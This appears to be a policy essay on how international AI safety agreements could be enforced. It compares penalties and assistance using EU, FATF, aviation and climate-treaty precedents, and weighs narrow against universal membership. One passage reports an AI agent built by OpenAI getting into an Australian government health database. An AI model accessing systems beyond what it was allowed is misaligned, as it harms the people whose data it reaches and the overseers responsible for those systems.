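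Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and the result depends heavily on treating a temporary lead as decisive. In the same scenario, a follower that cheats and overtakes the leader still reaches the final level of capability second, once the leader resumes work as scheduled. If all that matters is who reaches that level first, the follower gains much less by cheating and the case for harsh penalties weakens. The case is much stronger if a government could use a few months' lead to, for example, disable its rival's data centres. Governments may well disagree about whether a temporary lead is decisive, and those that believe it is will be the hardest to deter.

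An agreement's design can speed up the response to cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes agreements in which mechanisms on AI chips only help members verify compliance from those in which the chips themselves enforce the limits. If one side secretly finds a way around built-in limits, the other may need time to remove them from its own chips, while the cheater's lead grows. Under an agreement that relies on verification alone, the other side can abandon the limits at once, which reduces the expected gain from cheating. However, user states that had no part in the violation would still face the effects of the renewed race.

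### Which AI duties would need penalties

How demanding a duty is depends on who has to carry it out. For a state that hosts frontier developers, incident reporting is probably the least demanding duty. Reports take staff time and cause some embarrassment, so losing access to other members' reports for a year might be enough of a penalty for failing to file them. The exception is an incident serious enough to delay a valuable release, because the government then has much more to gain by hiding it.

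Testing before release is deeper, though how much deeper depends on the rule. A developer that already tests its models loses little if an outside evaluator repeats the work in two weeks, but it loses a great deal if a failed test blocks the release. A suitable penalty would be for the other members to bar untested models from their markets, since this takes away most of what the developer gained by skipping the test. Macron's proposed condition for market access is a step toward such a penalty.

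A cap on training compute is the deepest of the three, because it requires a state to give up a possible lead. Finke considers such a cap with the NATO countries and China as members. On the pessimistic assumption that members cannot halt one another's AI development, their main reason to comply would be to avoid damage to their reputations. Even that reason depends on trade between states with and without advanced AI remaining worthwhile, which is uncertain. The enforcement view implies that a cap backed only by reputation would probably fail.

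Finke also recommends that members be able to withdraw on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Such an easy exit weakens penalties that only take away votes or membership benefits, because they can't hurt a state more than leaving would. A compute cap would therefore need consequences that continue after a state has left, such as a refusal to sell it chips.

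The order is nearly reversed for a user state. It doesn't have to change anything to comply with a cap on frontier training. Incident reports are the most demanding of the three duties, and the main difficulty is a shortage of staff rather than a temptation to cheat.

### Threatening a state that cannot act

Managerial theorists reply that if a ministry has nobody who understands AI, penalizing the country for missing reports makes it poorer without producing the reports.

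Downs answers that limits on capacity are "only partly exogenous", meaning that governments partly choose them. Leaders decide how closely to supervise the officials who carry out a treaty, and they tend to take more interest after a scandal or a budget crisis. The officials may also find it easier to do less than they could. Apparent incapacity can therefore result from many small decisions not to make an effort. A serious penalty would change some of those decisions by giving leaders a reason to hire people and supervise them.

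Downs similarly argues that when a rule is vague because the negotiators disagreed, offering to clarify it may only reopen the dispute. Aid also creates what economists call moral hazard. If a government receives aid because it violated an agreement, it and other governments may conclude that complying isn't urgent.

This answer is much stronger for some states than for others. A government that has approved a very large data centre has found officials to deal with the land, the electricity and the taxes. If it has nobody who can inspect the computing, that is largely a choice, since the tax revenue could pay for an inspector. A small user state might have to take its AI officials from the tax office or the health ministry, and threatening a penalty doesn't give it more officials. Even a willing government needs a few years to train people, so a penalty for this year's missing report comes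 too early to help. A penalty for having no reporting office by an agreed date would at least target something the government can decide.

Both explanations can apply to the same country, and only evidence about which states violate agreements, and when, can show how common each is.

### Penalties and the decision to join

States can also avoid a penalty by never joining the agreement. Barrett argues that a climate treaty must meet three conditions at once: enough countries must participate, they must comply, and the treaty must require them to change their behaviour substantially. It's easy to meet one or two. Nearly every country has joined the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and compliance is perfect, but the convention doesn't require any of them to reduce emissions. The Call for Control of frontier AI is in a similar position.

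Fixing one condition tends to make the others harder to meet. After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for the carbon absorbed by their forests and land before they would ratify. This concession increased participation but reduced the agreement's depth. Even so, Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30 percent above its target. Barrett expects strong penalties to have a similar effect, with governments demanding weaker terms or staying out to avoid the penalties.

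Kyoto had a penalty, but it was badly designed. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in the first period, from 2008 to 2012, had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next. But the extra cut was measured from a new limit that the country itself had to accept, so it could hold out for a generous one. It could also miss the target again and carry the penalty forward. An AI agreement would repeat the mistake if it punished a state for exceeding its compute cap by lowering next year's cap, since the state could ignore that cap too.

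In the WTO, the injured side imposes the penalty. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002 and kept them after losing a WTO case over them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state in the next year's presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Members of the Montreal Protocol threatened both violators and non-members with a ban on trade in CFCs and products containing them, but never had to use it. The threat was credible because the ban would also have served the members' own interest by stopping production from moving to countries outside the agreement.

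Refusing to sell AI chips to states outside an agreement might work similarly, because it would keep untested development from moving there. But chip companies and the governments that tax them would lose revenue, which makes the threat less believable. Barrett also warns that trade penalties lack legitimacy if the agreement behind them is unfair, and may only provoke retaliation.

The evidence that penalties keep states away is weaker than the theory predicts. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues compared 211 global environmental treaties in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013). Treaties with specific numerical targets had about 30 percent fewer ratifications than similar treaties without them, while enforcement clauses made no significant difference. Treaties that offered assistance to developing countries had more than seven times as many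 ratifications as those that offered none. Downs likewise found that seven environmental agreements that began with few members and strong enforcement later grew by 308 percent on average, although their small initial size inflates that percentage.

Bernauer and colleagues admit that many of the enforcement clauses may be too weak to frighten any government. Their sample also contains only treaties that negotiators concluded, so it leaves out any that collapsed because a government refused to accept penalties.

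Major powers can keep strong penalties out of an agreement because such negotiations often proceed by consensus. Hovi and Skodvin expect the United States to support international enforcement when it would change other countries' behaviour a lot and American behaviour very little, and to oppose it when the reverse is true. The United States might therefore support penalties for transit states that let smuggled chips through, but oppose them for a host state whose developers release untested models. Such an agreement would punish the states with the fewest customs officers and leave unpunished the one violation that could cause a catastrophe.

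## The combined view that help should come first and penalties later

A government may send the secretariat no incident report because it has nobody to write one or because it is hiding an incident. On the combined view, an agreement should treat both cases alike at first, by asking what went wrong and offering help, and then raise the pressure on governments that still don't comply. Tallberg (2002) supports this view in *Paths to Compliance*, arguing from the European Union's record that help and penalties strengthen each other and that systems with only one of them tend to do worse.

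### The European Union's ladder

Much EU law consists of directives, which every member has to write into its national law, usually within two years. The European Commission, the EU's executive, checks whether members do so.

The EU helps states comply before any violation occurs. EU funds pay part of the cost of adapting, new members can negotiate extra time, and the Commission publishes guidance where a rule is unclear. The Commission has also financed exchanges of officials between national administrations. When it suspects a violation, it goes through up to five steps.

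1. Informal contact. The Commission asks the government for an explanation, which clears up most misunderstandings.
2. Formal notice. A letter opens the legal procedure. In July 2026, for example, the European Commission (2026) wrote to Malta, which did not require people to register when they took surface water, and gave it two months to respond.
3. Reasoned opinion. The Commission sets out its legal case in detail. It also names violators in press releases and published scoreboards.
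4. Court ruling. The Commission takes the state to the European Court of Justice, which has sided with it in about 90 percent of these judgments.
5. Fine. If the state ignores the ruling, the Commission repeats the formal steps and can ask the court for a daily penalty. It has had this power since 1993.

The Commission and the government can bargain at every step, and both would rather avoid a trial. Between 1978 and 2000, the Commission sent 15,577 formal notices to the twelve countries Tallberg counts. It followed 38 percent with a reasoned opinion and took 11 percent to court. His figures for 1999 also cover the informal stage and the fines.

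| When the case closed | Cases in 1999 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| During informal contact | 763 | 40.2% |
| After formal notice | 593 | 31.2% |
| After reasoned opinion | 435 | 22.9% |
| After referral to court, before a ruling | 40 | 2.1% |
| After the ruling, before the penalty procedure | 46 | 2.4% |
| During the penalty procedure | 23 | 1.2% |

About 94 percent of the 1,900 cases closed before they reached the court. Tallberg concludes that violations in the EU are fairly common but seldom last long. But a case can close because the government changed its law, because it had done nothing wrong, or because the Commission stopped pursuing it, and the totals don't separate these reasons.

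The history of the fines is better evidence that the penalties at the top of the ladder matter. Before 1993, the Commission could only respond to an ignored ruling by starting another case, and the number of ignored rulings kept growing. The threat of fines began to reduce that number. France, for instance, settled one case fifteen years after the complaint and eleven years after the ruling. From 1997 to 2000, the Commission proposed fines of €6,000 to €264,000 a day in 21 cases, and the court had to impose only one, on Greece for dumping waste in Crete. The Commission also tightened its other procedures in the same decade, so the fines may not explain all of the improvement.

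A weak final penalty can fail to change a rich violator's behavior. The WTO lets an injured state withdraw trade benefits worth only about as much as its loss. When the EU lost a case over its ban on hormone-treated beef, it accepted the retaliation and kept the ban.

The ladder can also push a government to fix its own procedures. Italy needed a parliamentary vote for each directive, and its governments changed often. A fifth of its formal notices ended in a referral to court, against 3 percent of Denmark's. Italy later changed the procedure, and its record improved. But Tallberg distinguishes such problems from the lasting incapacity of many developing countries. Italy already had ministries, lawyers and inspectors. A state that had to create an AI regulator from nothing could do little in the two months that Malta had to reply.

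Another advantage of the EU system is that the Commission can open cases itself, often after complaints from citizens and companies. It opened more than 800 a year on average over two decades. In the WTO, where only governments can complain, the figure was about 30. Governments fear retaliation and diplomatic trouble, and EU members almost never take one another to court. An AI secretariat could likewise accept complaints from researchers, users and rival developers. This would most help states with few officials, which could learn of problems they had no staff to look for.

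### When the enforcer needs the members' support

The EU has used the ladder much less since Tallberg wrote. *Where Have the Guardians Gone?* (Kelemen and Pavone 2022) found that the Commission opened 67 percent fewer cases in 2018 than in 2004 and referred 87 percent fewer to court, although the EU had gained members.

Some scholars think that governments obey more often, or that early talks now resolve more disputes. Kelemen and Pavone reject both as the main explanation. They conclude from about two dozen interviews with EU officials that the Commission's leaders feared angering governments whose support they needed for new laws. In 2007 the Commission added a round of structured talks before the formal notice. Its own civil servants overwhelmingly opposed the change and complained that it hampered enforcement and invited political interference.

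The retreat is not complete. I-CONnect's *The watchdog is still watching* points to recent cases against Italy over fairly minor breaches. Hofmann adds that cases brought through national courts have risen sharply, even though EU court judgments against member states are back to levels last seen in the 1980s. These private lawsuits depend on courts that will rule against their own government, and many members of a global AI agreement lack such courts.

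This history makes Tallberg's table harder to interpret, because few cases reach the court whether governments give in early or the Commission does. An AI secretariat would be under similar pressure, since it would need the governments it might open cases against to fund it and to agree to any stricter protocol. Letting a separate office decide whether to open a case would be safer, provided the office had its own funding and took no part in negotiations.

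### Whether the donor wants a stronger partner

In an AI agreement, the rich members would probably both pay for the help and impose many of the penalties. The form of the penalties affects how much help these members want to give.

Suppose a donor pays a poor state 5 units a year to investigate and report AI incidents. A usable report is worth 10 to the donor and costs the state 1 to produce. The state's ministry always tries, but it fails in three years out of ten. With training, it would fail in only one. The donor can see when a report is missing but not whether the ministry tried.

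Under a suspension rule, cooperation stops for one year after each failure and then resumes. During that year, the donor pays nothing and the recipient reports nothing. Under a compensation rule, cooperation continues, but the recipient owes the donor a fixed sum for every failure.

Let q be the share of working years in which the ministry fails. Suspension adds an average of q idle years to each working year, so the donor's average yearly gain is (10(1 − q) − 5) / (1 + q) and the recipient's is 4 / (1 + q). If the recipient instead pays the donor compensation of F for each failure, the donor's average yearly gain is 10(1 − q) − 5 + qF and the recipient's is 4 − qF.

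| Average gain per year | Untrained (q = 0.3) | Trained (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension: donor | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Suspension: recipient | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Compensation of 10: donor | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Compensation of 10: recipient | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Compensation of 12: donor | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Compensation of 12: recipient | 0.4 | 2.8 |

Under suspension, both sides want the training, and the donor would pay up to 2.1 a year for it. Compensation of 10 fully covers the donor's loss from each failure, so the donor has no reason to pay for training. With compensation of 12, the donor does slightly better if the ministry stays weak. This changes if the ministry is so weak that the recipient would rather leave. If the ministry failed every second year, compensation of 10 would cost the recipient an average of 5 a year, more than the 4 it earns from taking part. The donor would then have to pay for training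 or lose the arrangement.

Freezing a year's aid while still demanding the report falls between the two rules, because it amounts to compensation of 5. Training would then be worth 1.0 a year to the donor, about half its value under suspension.

The example holds the aid fixed, but a real recipient that expected to pay penalties often might bargain for more aid. It also assumes that money can make up for a missing report. If the report would have revealed the first sign of a catastrophe, no poor state could pay enough to make up for it, so the donor would want a competent ministry under either rule. The perverse incentive is therefore most likely for routine duties.

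Suspension also has a drawback, since the other members lose a year of reports from a country they may already know little about. A simple alternative is to pay any fines into a common training fund instead of to the state that complained. In the example, the donor would then gain 2 a year from an untrained ministry and 4 from a trained one, so it would want the ministry trained without anyone having to stop cooperating.

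### A public list of weak regulators

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. It has 40 members and works with nine regional bodies, which assess countries and help them improve. Its penalties depend largely on publicity.

A country that does badly in its assessment may enter a review. If it makes too little progress, it agrees an action plan with the FATF, and its government makes a high-level political commitment to carry it out. The FATF then puts the country on a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, usually called the grey list. To leave the list, the country has to complete all or nearly all of the plan, and inspectors visit to confirm that the reforms are under way. The FATF puts the most dangerous cases on a black list. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four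 Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to apply closer checks to dealings with Myanmar.

Most listed countries eventually satisfy the FATF. *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by Madagascar's financial intelligence unit, SAMIFIN, reports that by October 2024 the FATF had publicly identified 112 countries and jurisdictions and had removed 85 of them, about three quarters, after reforms. Some might have reformed without being named, and there is no comparison group to test this. Removal also reflects compliance with an action plan, so it doesn't show that criminals laundered less money.

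Individual cases are more informative about weak states. In October 2026, the FATF removed Côte d'Ivoire from its grey list after two years, Monaco after two years and four months, Bulgaria after three years and the Democratic Republic of the Congo after four. According to the FATF (2026), Congo had named supervisors for the non-bank businesses that the rules cover, drawn up a plan for supervising them and given its financial intelligence unit adequate resources. One of the world's poorest countries therefore built much of the machinery its laws required, though it took longer than the others. Côte d'Ivoire took four months less than Monaco, which is far richer. This suggests that wealth alone doesn't determine the pace, although the countries' action plans differed in difficulty.

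Haiti has been on the FATF's grey list since June 2021 and has missed all its deadlines. The FATF acknowledges the country's security crisis and encourages it to continue. It has been less patient with Vietnam, which it put on notice in October 2026 for stalling, according to *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026). Supporters of the combined view want this distinction, but Haiti remains on the list.

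Grey-listing harms countries even though the FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to them. The US Treasury tells American banks to consider the FATF's position when they review their own policies, and a cautious bank may decide that customers in a small, listed country aren't worth the trouble. Families waiting for money from abroad can then suffer because a ministry failed to supervise casinos. The FATF warns against cutting off whole classes of customers and asks governments not to disrupt humanitarian aid or the money that migrants send home.

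In October 2024, the FATF changed its criteria for choosing which countries to review. Business Standard quotes the new criteria, which give priority to FATF members, most high-income countries, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets, up from about $5 billion. The FATF (2024) now leaves out the least developed countries unless it finds that they pose a significant risk, and it can give those it does review two years to improve before any listing. It expected the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list. Tom Keatinge, a finance and security specialist quoted in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), wanted the FATF to also hold the big financial centres that enable illicit flows to higher standards.

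Members of the Financial Action Task Force decide every listing by consensus (FIA, 2025), so a powerful member can block its own listing or an ally's. If an AI agreement copied this rule, its list might never include the United States or China.

### Safety audits and the right to fly

In aviation, one body judges national regulators and individual governments impose the penalties. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited governments' oversight of air safety since 1999. Its auditors check whether a state has aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors, a working licensing system and the means to make airlines fix problems. ICAO publishes results and issues a public warning if a state leaves a serious danger unresolved, but it can't stop an airline from flying.

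The United States can do so in its own airspace. Since 1992, its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards. If a regulator falls short, airlines from that country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. American airlines also stop selling seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

India's experience supports Downs's argument that governments partly choose their incapacity. In January 2014, facing a downgrade, its cabinet approved 75 more full-time inspectors. The FAA downgraded India at the end of that month and restored its rating in April 2015. Mexico regained its rating in a little over two years, from 2021 to 2023. Thailand, which the FAA downgraded in December 2015, did not regain its rating until April 2025, although ICAO had lifted its own warning in 2017. Thai Airways had stopped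 flying to the United States shortly before the downgrade, so Thailand had little to lose, which may partly explain the delay. Three cases can't establish how much the penalty contributed, especially since the countries were also getting technical advice.

The penalty falls on airlines, including well-run ones, for their government's failings. It can let foreign carriers take over a poor country's most profitable routes. However unsafe a country's aviation is, the restriction has little effect if its airlines have no prospect of flying to America.

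### Who could threaten whom in an AI agreement

An AI agreement could provide for audits of national regulators, as in aviation. Inspectors would check whether a host state's regulator has the legal power to enter a data centre, staff who understand test reports, and a way to stop a release. They would not need to see any developer's model, which should make the audits easier for governments to accept. A poor result would lead first to an agreed plan, paid advisers and a deadline, and only then to a public listing.

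The penalty for a host state could also follow the aviation model. Other members would bar new frontier models from that state until its regulator passed, but leave existing models in use. Businesses abroad would keep the systems they relied on, so the threat would be easier for importing governments to carry out. But only a very large market such as the EU could do much harm to a leading American or Chinese developer, and it would also deny its own companies the newest models. The threat is most believable when another developer offers a model that is nearly as good.

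Chip-exporting governments have a stronger position against a transit state that lets smuggled chips through. They could require extra checks on every shipment there, and refuse sales if customs officials did nothing with the training and equipment they received. The transit state's own market is usually small, and sellers could send the chips elsewhere while demand was high. Most of the harm would fall on local universities and companies that had smuggled nothing, which is also a problem with the grey list. Exempting small orders for identified buyers would reduce this harm.

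Threatening a user state with few officials makes little sense, because cutting off its access to models or incident warnings would leave it less safe and would not produce a report. The FATF's revised criteria suggest that it would be better to leave such states out of the review unless their data centres or chip trade exceed an agreed size. If such a state refused free help year after year, members could suspend its vote on reporting rules.

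User states can also make threats, mainly against companies, as the Philippines did when it blocked Grok. Several governments acting together could hurt a developer far more than one could. But they would need visible harm to act on, and the harm from a developer that had skipped its tests might not be visible until it was too late.

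## Whether to bind a few states first or every state

A few governments could make most of the threats and offer most of the rewards that might hold an AI agreement together, because they host frontier developers, control the supply of chips or have very large markets. These governments could bind themselves first and bring in other countries later, or every state could negotiate from the start. Starting with a few would spare a state with few officials a lot of work, but that state might later have to accept rules it had no part in writing.

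### Where the computing power is

In 2024 the world had 13.8 gigawatts of identified data centre capacity meant mainly for AI, according to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026). The United States had 9.2 gigawatts, or 67 percent. Texas, Virginia and Tennessee together had 4.8 gigawatts, slightly more than all the countries outside North America combined. Three countries have 81 percent of the AI capacity in the study, and the ten largest national markets have 93 percent.

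Researchers can only count the sites they identify, so these shares may be too low for countries that publish little about their data centres. Other estimates still show that capacity is concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts about half of all data centre capacity, AI and non-AI, in the United States and much of the rest in China. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific region host over 90 percent of leading firms' projected AI compute.

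Africa has data centres, but little of the reliable electricity and few of the chips that frontier AI needs. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) counts 64 centres in South Africa, 28 in Nigeria and 19 in Kenya, and notes that much of West and Central Africa has blackouts every day. Developing a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Researchers and developers in all 54 African countries have access to fewer than 1,000, according to a figure from Gill, the UN envoy, reported in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026).

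An agreement among ten governments could therefore cover about 93 percent of AI capacity. Covering the remaining 7 percent would require well over a hundred more governments to be able to enforce the rules. User states would also benefit from a narrow agreement without doing anything. If American and Chinese officials made developers test their models properly, people in Sierra Leone would be safer even if their own officials never read the test reports.

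If an agreement binds only a few states first, they would have to include the states that supply AI chips as well as the states that host them. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the processors. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Taiwan's disputed status makes it awkward to include in any treaty, but nuclear inspections offer a precedent. Taiwan is not a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it accepts inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

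A small group can also move faster. The United States and China already have a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Downs found that some environmental agreements began with few members and strong enforcement and later grew a great deal.

### What three proposals ask of states without frontier AI

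*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal. It contains a full draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods.

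The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a level that between 50 and 100 existing models had passed by mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The United States and China would make up the Executive Council, at least initially. Each could veto decisions by the technical staff, and together they could amend the treaty for everyone. Other members could only send them recommendations.

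Two governments would run the treaty, but every member would have to carry it out. Among other things, each would have to:

- find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip) within 120 days, move it to a declared site and update the register every 90 days;
- give 14 days' notice before anyone transfers AI chips;
- have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working close to banned topics and punishes violations;
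- admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council calling for an inspection;
- acknowledge another member's complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a university or a bank could own a cluster that size. If all the GPUs in Gill's figure for Africa were H100s, they could form at most 58 clusters large enough to declare. Many user states would have an empty register, but an official can't honestly sign one without first asking the universities, banks and telecoms companies what they own. The secretariat could save officials much of this work by collecting sales records from chip makers itself.

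None of the fifteen articles promises technical assistance, although the Council's members would fund the regular budget. In a separate essay on countries outside the agreement, MIRI recommends that wealthier members share the costs and provide technical help. It acknowledges that small countries are the most likely to hesitate, because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies and they have less intelligence capacity of their own.

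Staying out would leave a state worse off than joining. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, and MIRI also suggests banning imports of their AI services. As a last resort, the draft would let members sabotage or bomb facilities in any country, member or not, if they had credible evidence that someone there was working toward superintelligence. A government could therefore face an attack over a project in its data centres that it didn't know about.

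*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers could keep training large models unless auditors found an unacceptable risk, and the government would then have to make them pause. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, would set the risk threshold and carry out the most sensitive audits. Accredited private firms could check developers' security and management.

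This treaty would also need the United States and China to be effective. A user state's main job would be to make local cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computing power each one uses. Its customs office would help track chips. These are realistic tasks for a country with a working financial regulator, since banks already have to know their customers. For countries without a safety institute, Scholefield and colleagues mention other researchers' idea of regional institutes shared by several states. They think trade and a share in AI's benefits are the most promising incentives to join.

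The idea of using trade goes back at least to 2023, when Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, the organisation would check whether a state met international standards. To keep its certificate, the state would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The scheme resembles the aviation audits, with loss of market access as the penalty.

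Certification could spread quickly if the United States and China adopted it, because few countries could afford to lose both markets. It might also penalize the wrong states. A country with no developers could easily meet a standard on training, but it would still need officials who could tell whether an imported service ran on a model from an uncertified country. Without them, it could fail certification, and its software companies could lose their export markets even though they had done nothing dangerous.

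The number of states that matter depends heavily on where negotiators set the training threshold. Scholefield and colleagues collected proposals ranging from 10²¹ operations (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil) through 10²³ (Tolga Bilge) to 10²⁵ (the campaign group PauseAI). Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s could reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days, and the other times below are calculated from that estimate.

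| Operations in training | Proposal or law | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 18 hours |
| 10²² | MIRI draft, approval needed | 1 week |
| 10²³ | Bilge | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft, ban; Trager and colleagues | 2 years |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; EU AI Act | 20 years |

If the training-compute threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, only countries with large data centres have anything to enforce. At 10²¹, a university department could exceed the threshold overnight, so every country would need someone to stop it. A negotiator who wants a low threshold for safety therefore also needs nearly every country to join, and needs inspectors in countries that have none.

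### How a narrow agreement could leak

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must eventually reach every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Training also keeps getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues use a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, it would take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that clusters below 100 may be quite hard to find. On these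 numbers, an agreement that relied on watching large data centres would start to lose its ability to detect dangerous training in about two years, and the number of countries able to host a dangerous project would grow every year.

MIRI's solution is to ban research that makes training more efficient. But researchers can work anywhere with a laptop, so this ban depends on small states even more than the chip limit does. MIRI worries that researchers would move to countries outside the agreement, or that members would secretly place projects there.

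Some governments would welcome AI developers. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively and offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies operating with AI agents (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). A developer would still need chips and power there, but could get them fairly soon if it had the money. Finke considers a country outside an agreement that acquires enough chips to train at the agreed limit, which would put it roughly level with the leading members. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre will take 12 months to build. Finke adds that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might give them legal grounds to leave, because treaty law allows withdrawal after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances.

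Companies already use computing power in other countries to get around rules on chips. Chinese developers could not import Nvidia's best chips, so they rented them in data centres abroad. In response, the US has required a licence since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

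The rule is good evidence that location matters, since controls on shipments to China had left a gap large enough for the United States to act on. It also supports starting with a few states. Because the United States controls the chips, it could set conditions for data centres in other countries without a treaty and without their governments having any AI inspectors. This works only while nobody else sells comparable chips. If China began exporting them, the United States could no longer close such a gap alone.

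Models with downloadable weights are harder to contain. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best such model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If a closed model became able to break into power grids this spring, people in every country could perhaps download a model with that ability by the end of the year.

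This is often an argument for including every state, but I think it shows less than that.

 

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a government such as Ghana's or Peru's can't recall them, whatever treaty it has ratified. Scher and colleagues concede that stopping people from using models already released is not feasible. Controls therefore have to come before publication, and only the government of the developer's country can impose them. For an agreement to test open models before release, China's participation would matter far more than that of another hundred states that only use the models. After release, those user states can still protect their banks and hospitals, but they need warnings and technical help for this more than enforcement duties.

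AI can also cause harm across borders without anyone downloading anything. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent built by OpenAI, an American company, had got into a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation. An agreement among hosts could oblige them to warn the affected country, but a country outside the agreement would have no way to complain if they didn't.

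### What governments without frontier AI ask for

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's 2026 general debate, up from five in 2022. Many speakers wanted a part in making the rules. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, called for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said Africa must have a stake in shaping them. At a Security Council session the same week, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to developing countries receiving standards they had not adequately helped to create, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

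Others put access first. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable technology, and Congo's prime minister backed the proposed UN fund for AI capacity. Congo and South Africa also brought up their minerals, and Congo linked cobalt to AI infrastructure. A country with no AI industry may still have something the industry needs.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". India claimed that each nation has a right to develop its own models. The MIRI draft would conflict with both positions. An Indian university would need permission from an American and a Chinese inspector to train a general-purpose model for more than about a week on 16 H100s. India and Pakistan both stayed outside the NPT, which lets only some states keep nuclear weapons, and built their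 own. If an AI agreement offered a similar bargain, they would probably act on these objections too.

Some governments do not want more safety rules. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." A universal negotiation would include Nigeria and Argentina as well as Barbados, and could well produce a weaker text than the hosts would write alone. But the hosts cannot be relied on to write strict rules either. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

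At Bridgetown, Mottley proposed that governments have the power to shut off models they buy. A small country would struggle to get a developer to accept this. Host governments could require their developers to include the power in all government contracts, which would extend it to buyers whose countries had not joined the agreement. This would not cover downloaded models, which have no supplier to shut them off. It also would not meet Mottley's other demand, because Washington and Beijing could later withdraw the right.

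Meanwhile, China has offered developing countries the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it launched in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 signatories, most of them low- or middle-income countries, according to Mills. The organisation emphasises technology transfer and development more than safety, which is close to what Bangladesh and Congo asked for, although a signature does not show how much technology a country will receive.

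Whether the organisation helps or hinders a narrow agreement depends mostly on whether China is a member of both. The organisation gives its members an alternative if a Western-led agreement shuts them out, and refusing to sell chips to outsiders would put little pressure on a country that could get them from China. If China joined a narrow agreement, however, it could use the organisation to bring in 29 countries that already have reason to cooperate with China.

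### What would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree more about the order in which states should join than about which states should eventually be bound. Scher and colleagues want nearly every state in their agreement eventually, and sketch a path that begins with measures between the United States and China. They argue that this order can work if the first members have time to bring in other governments before developers there catch up. If the best outside developer is two years behind, the members have about two years to bring in its government, but if it is six months behind, they have to include that government from the start. Researchers already measure the gap between American and Chinese models, and could do the same for the best developers in other countries.

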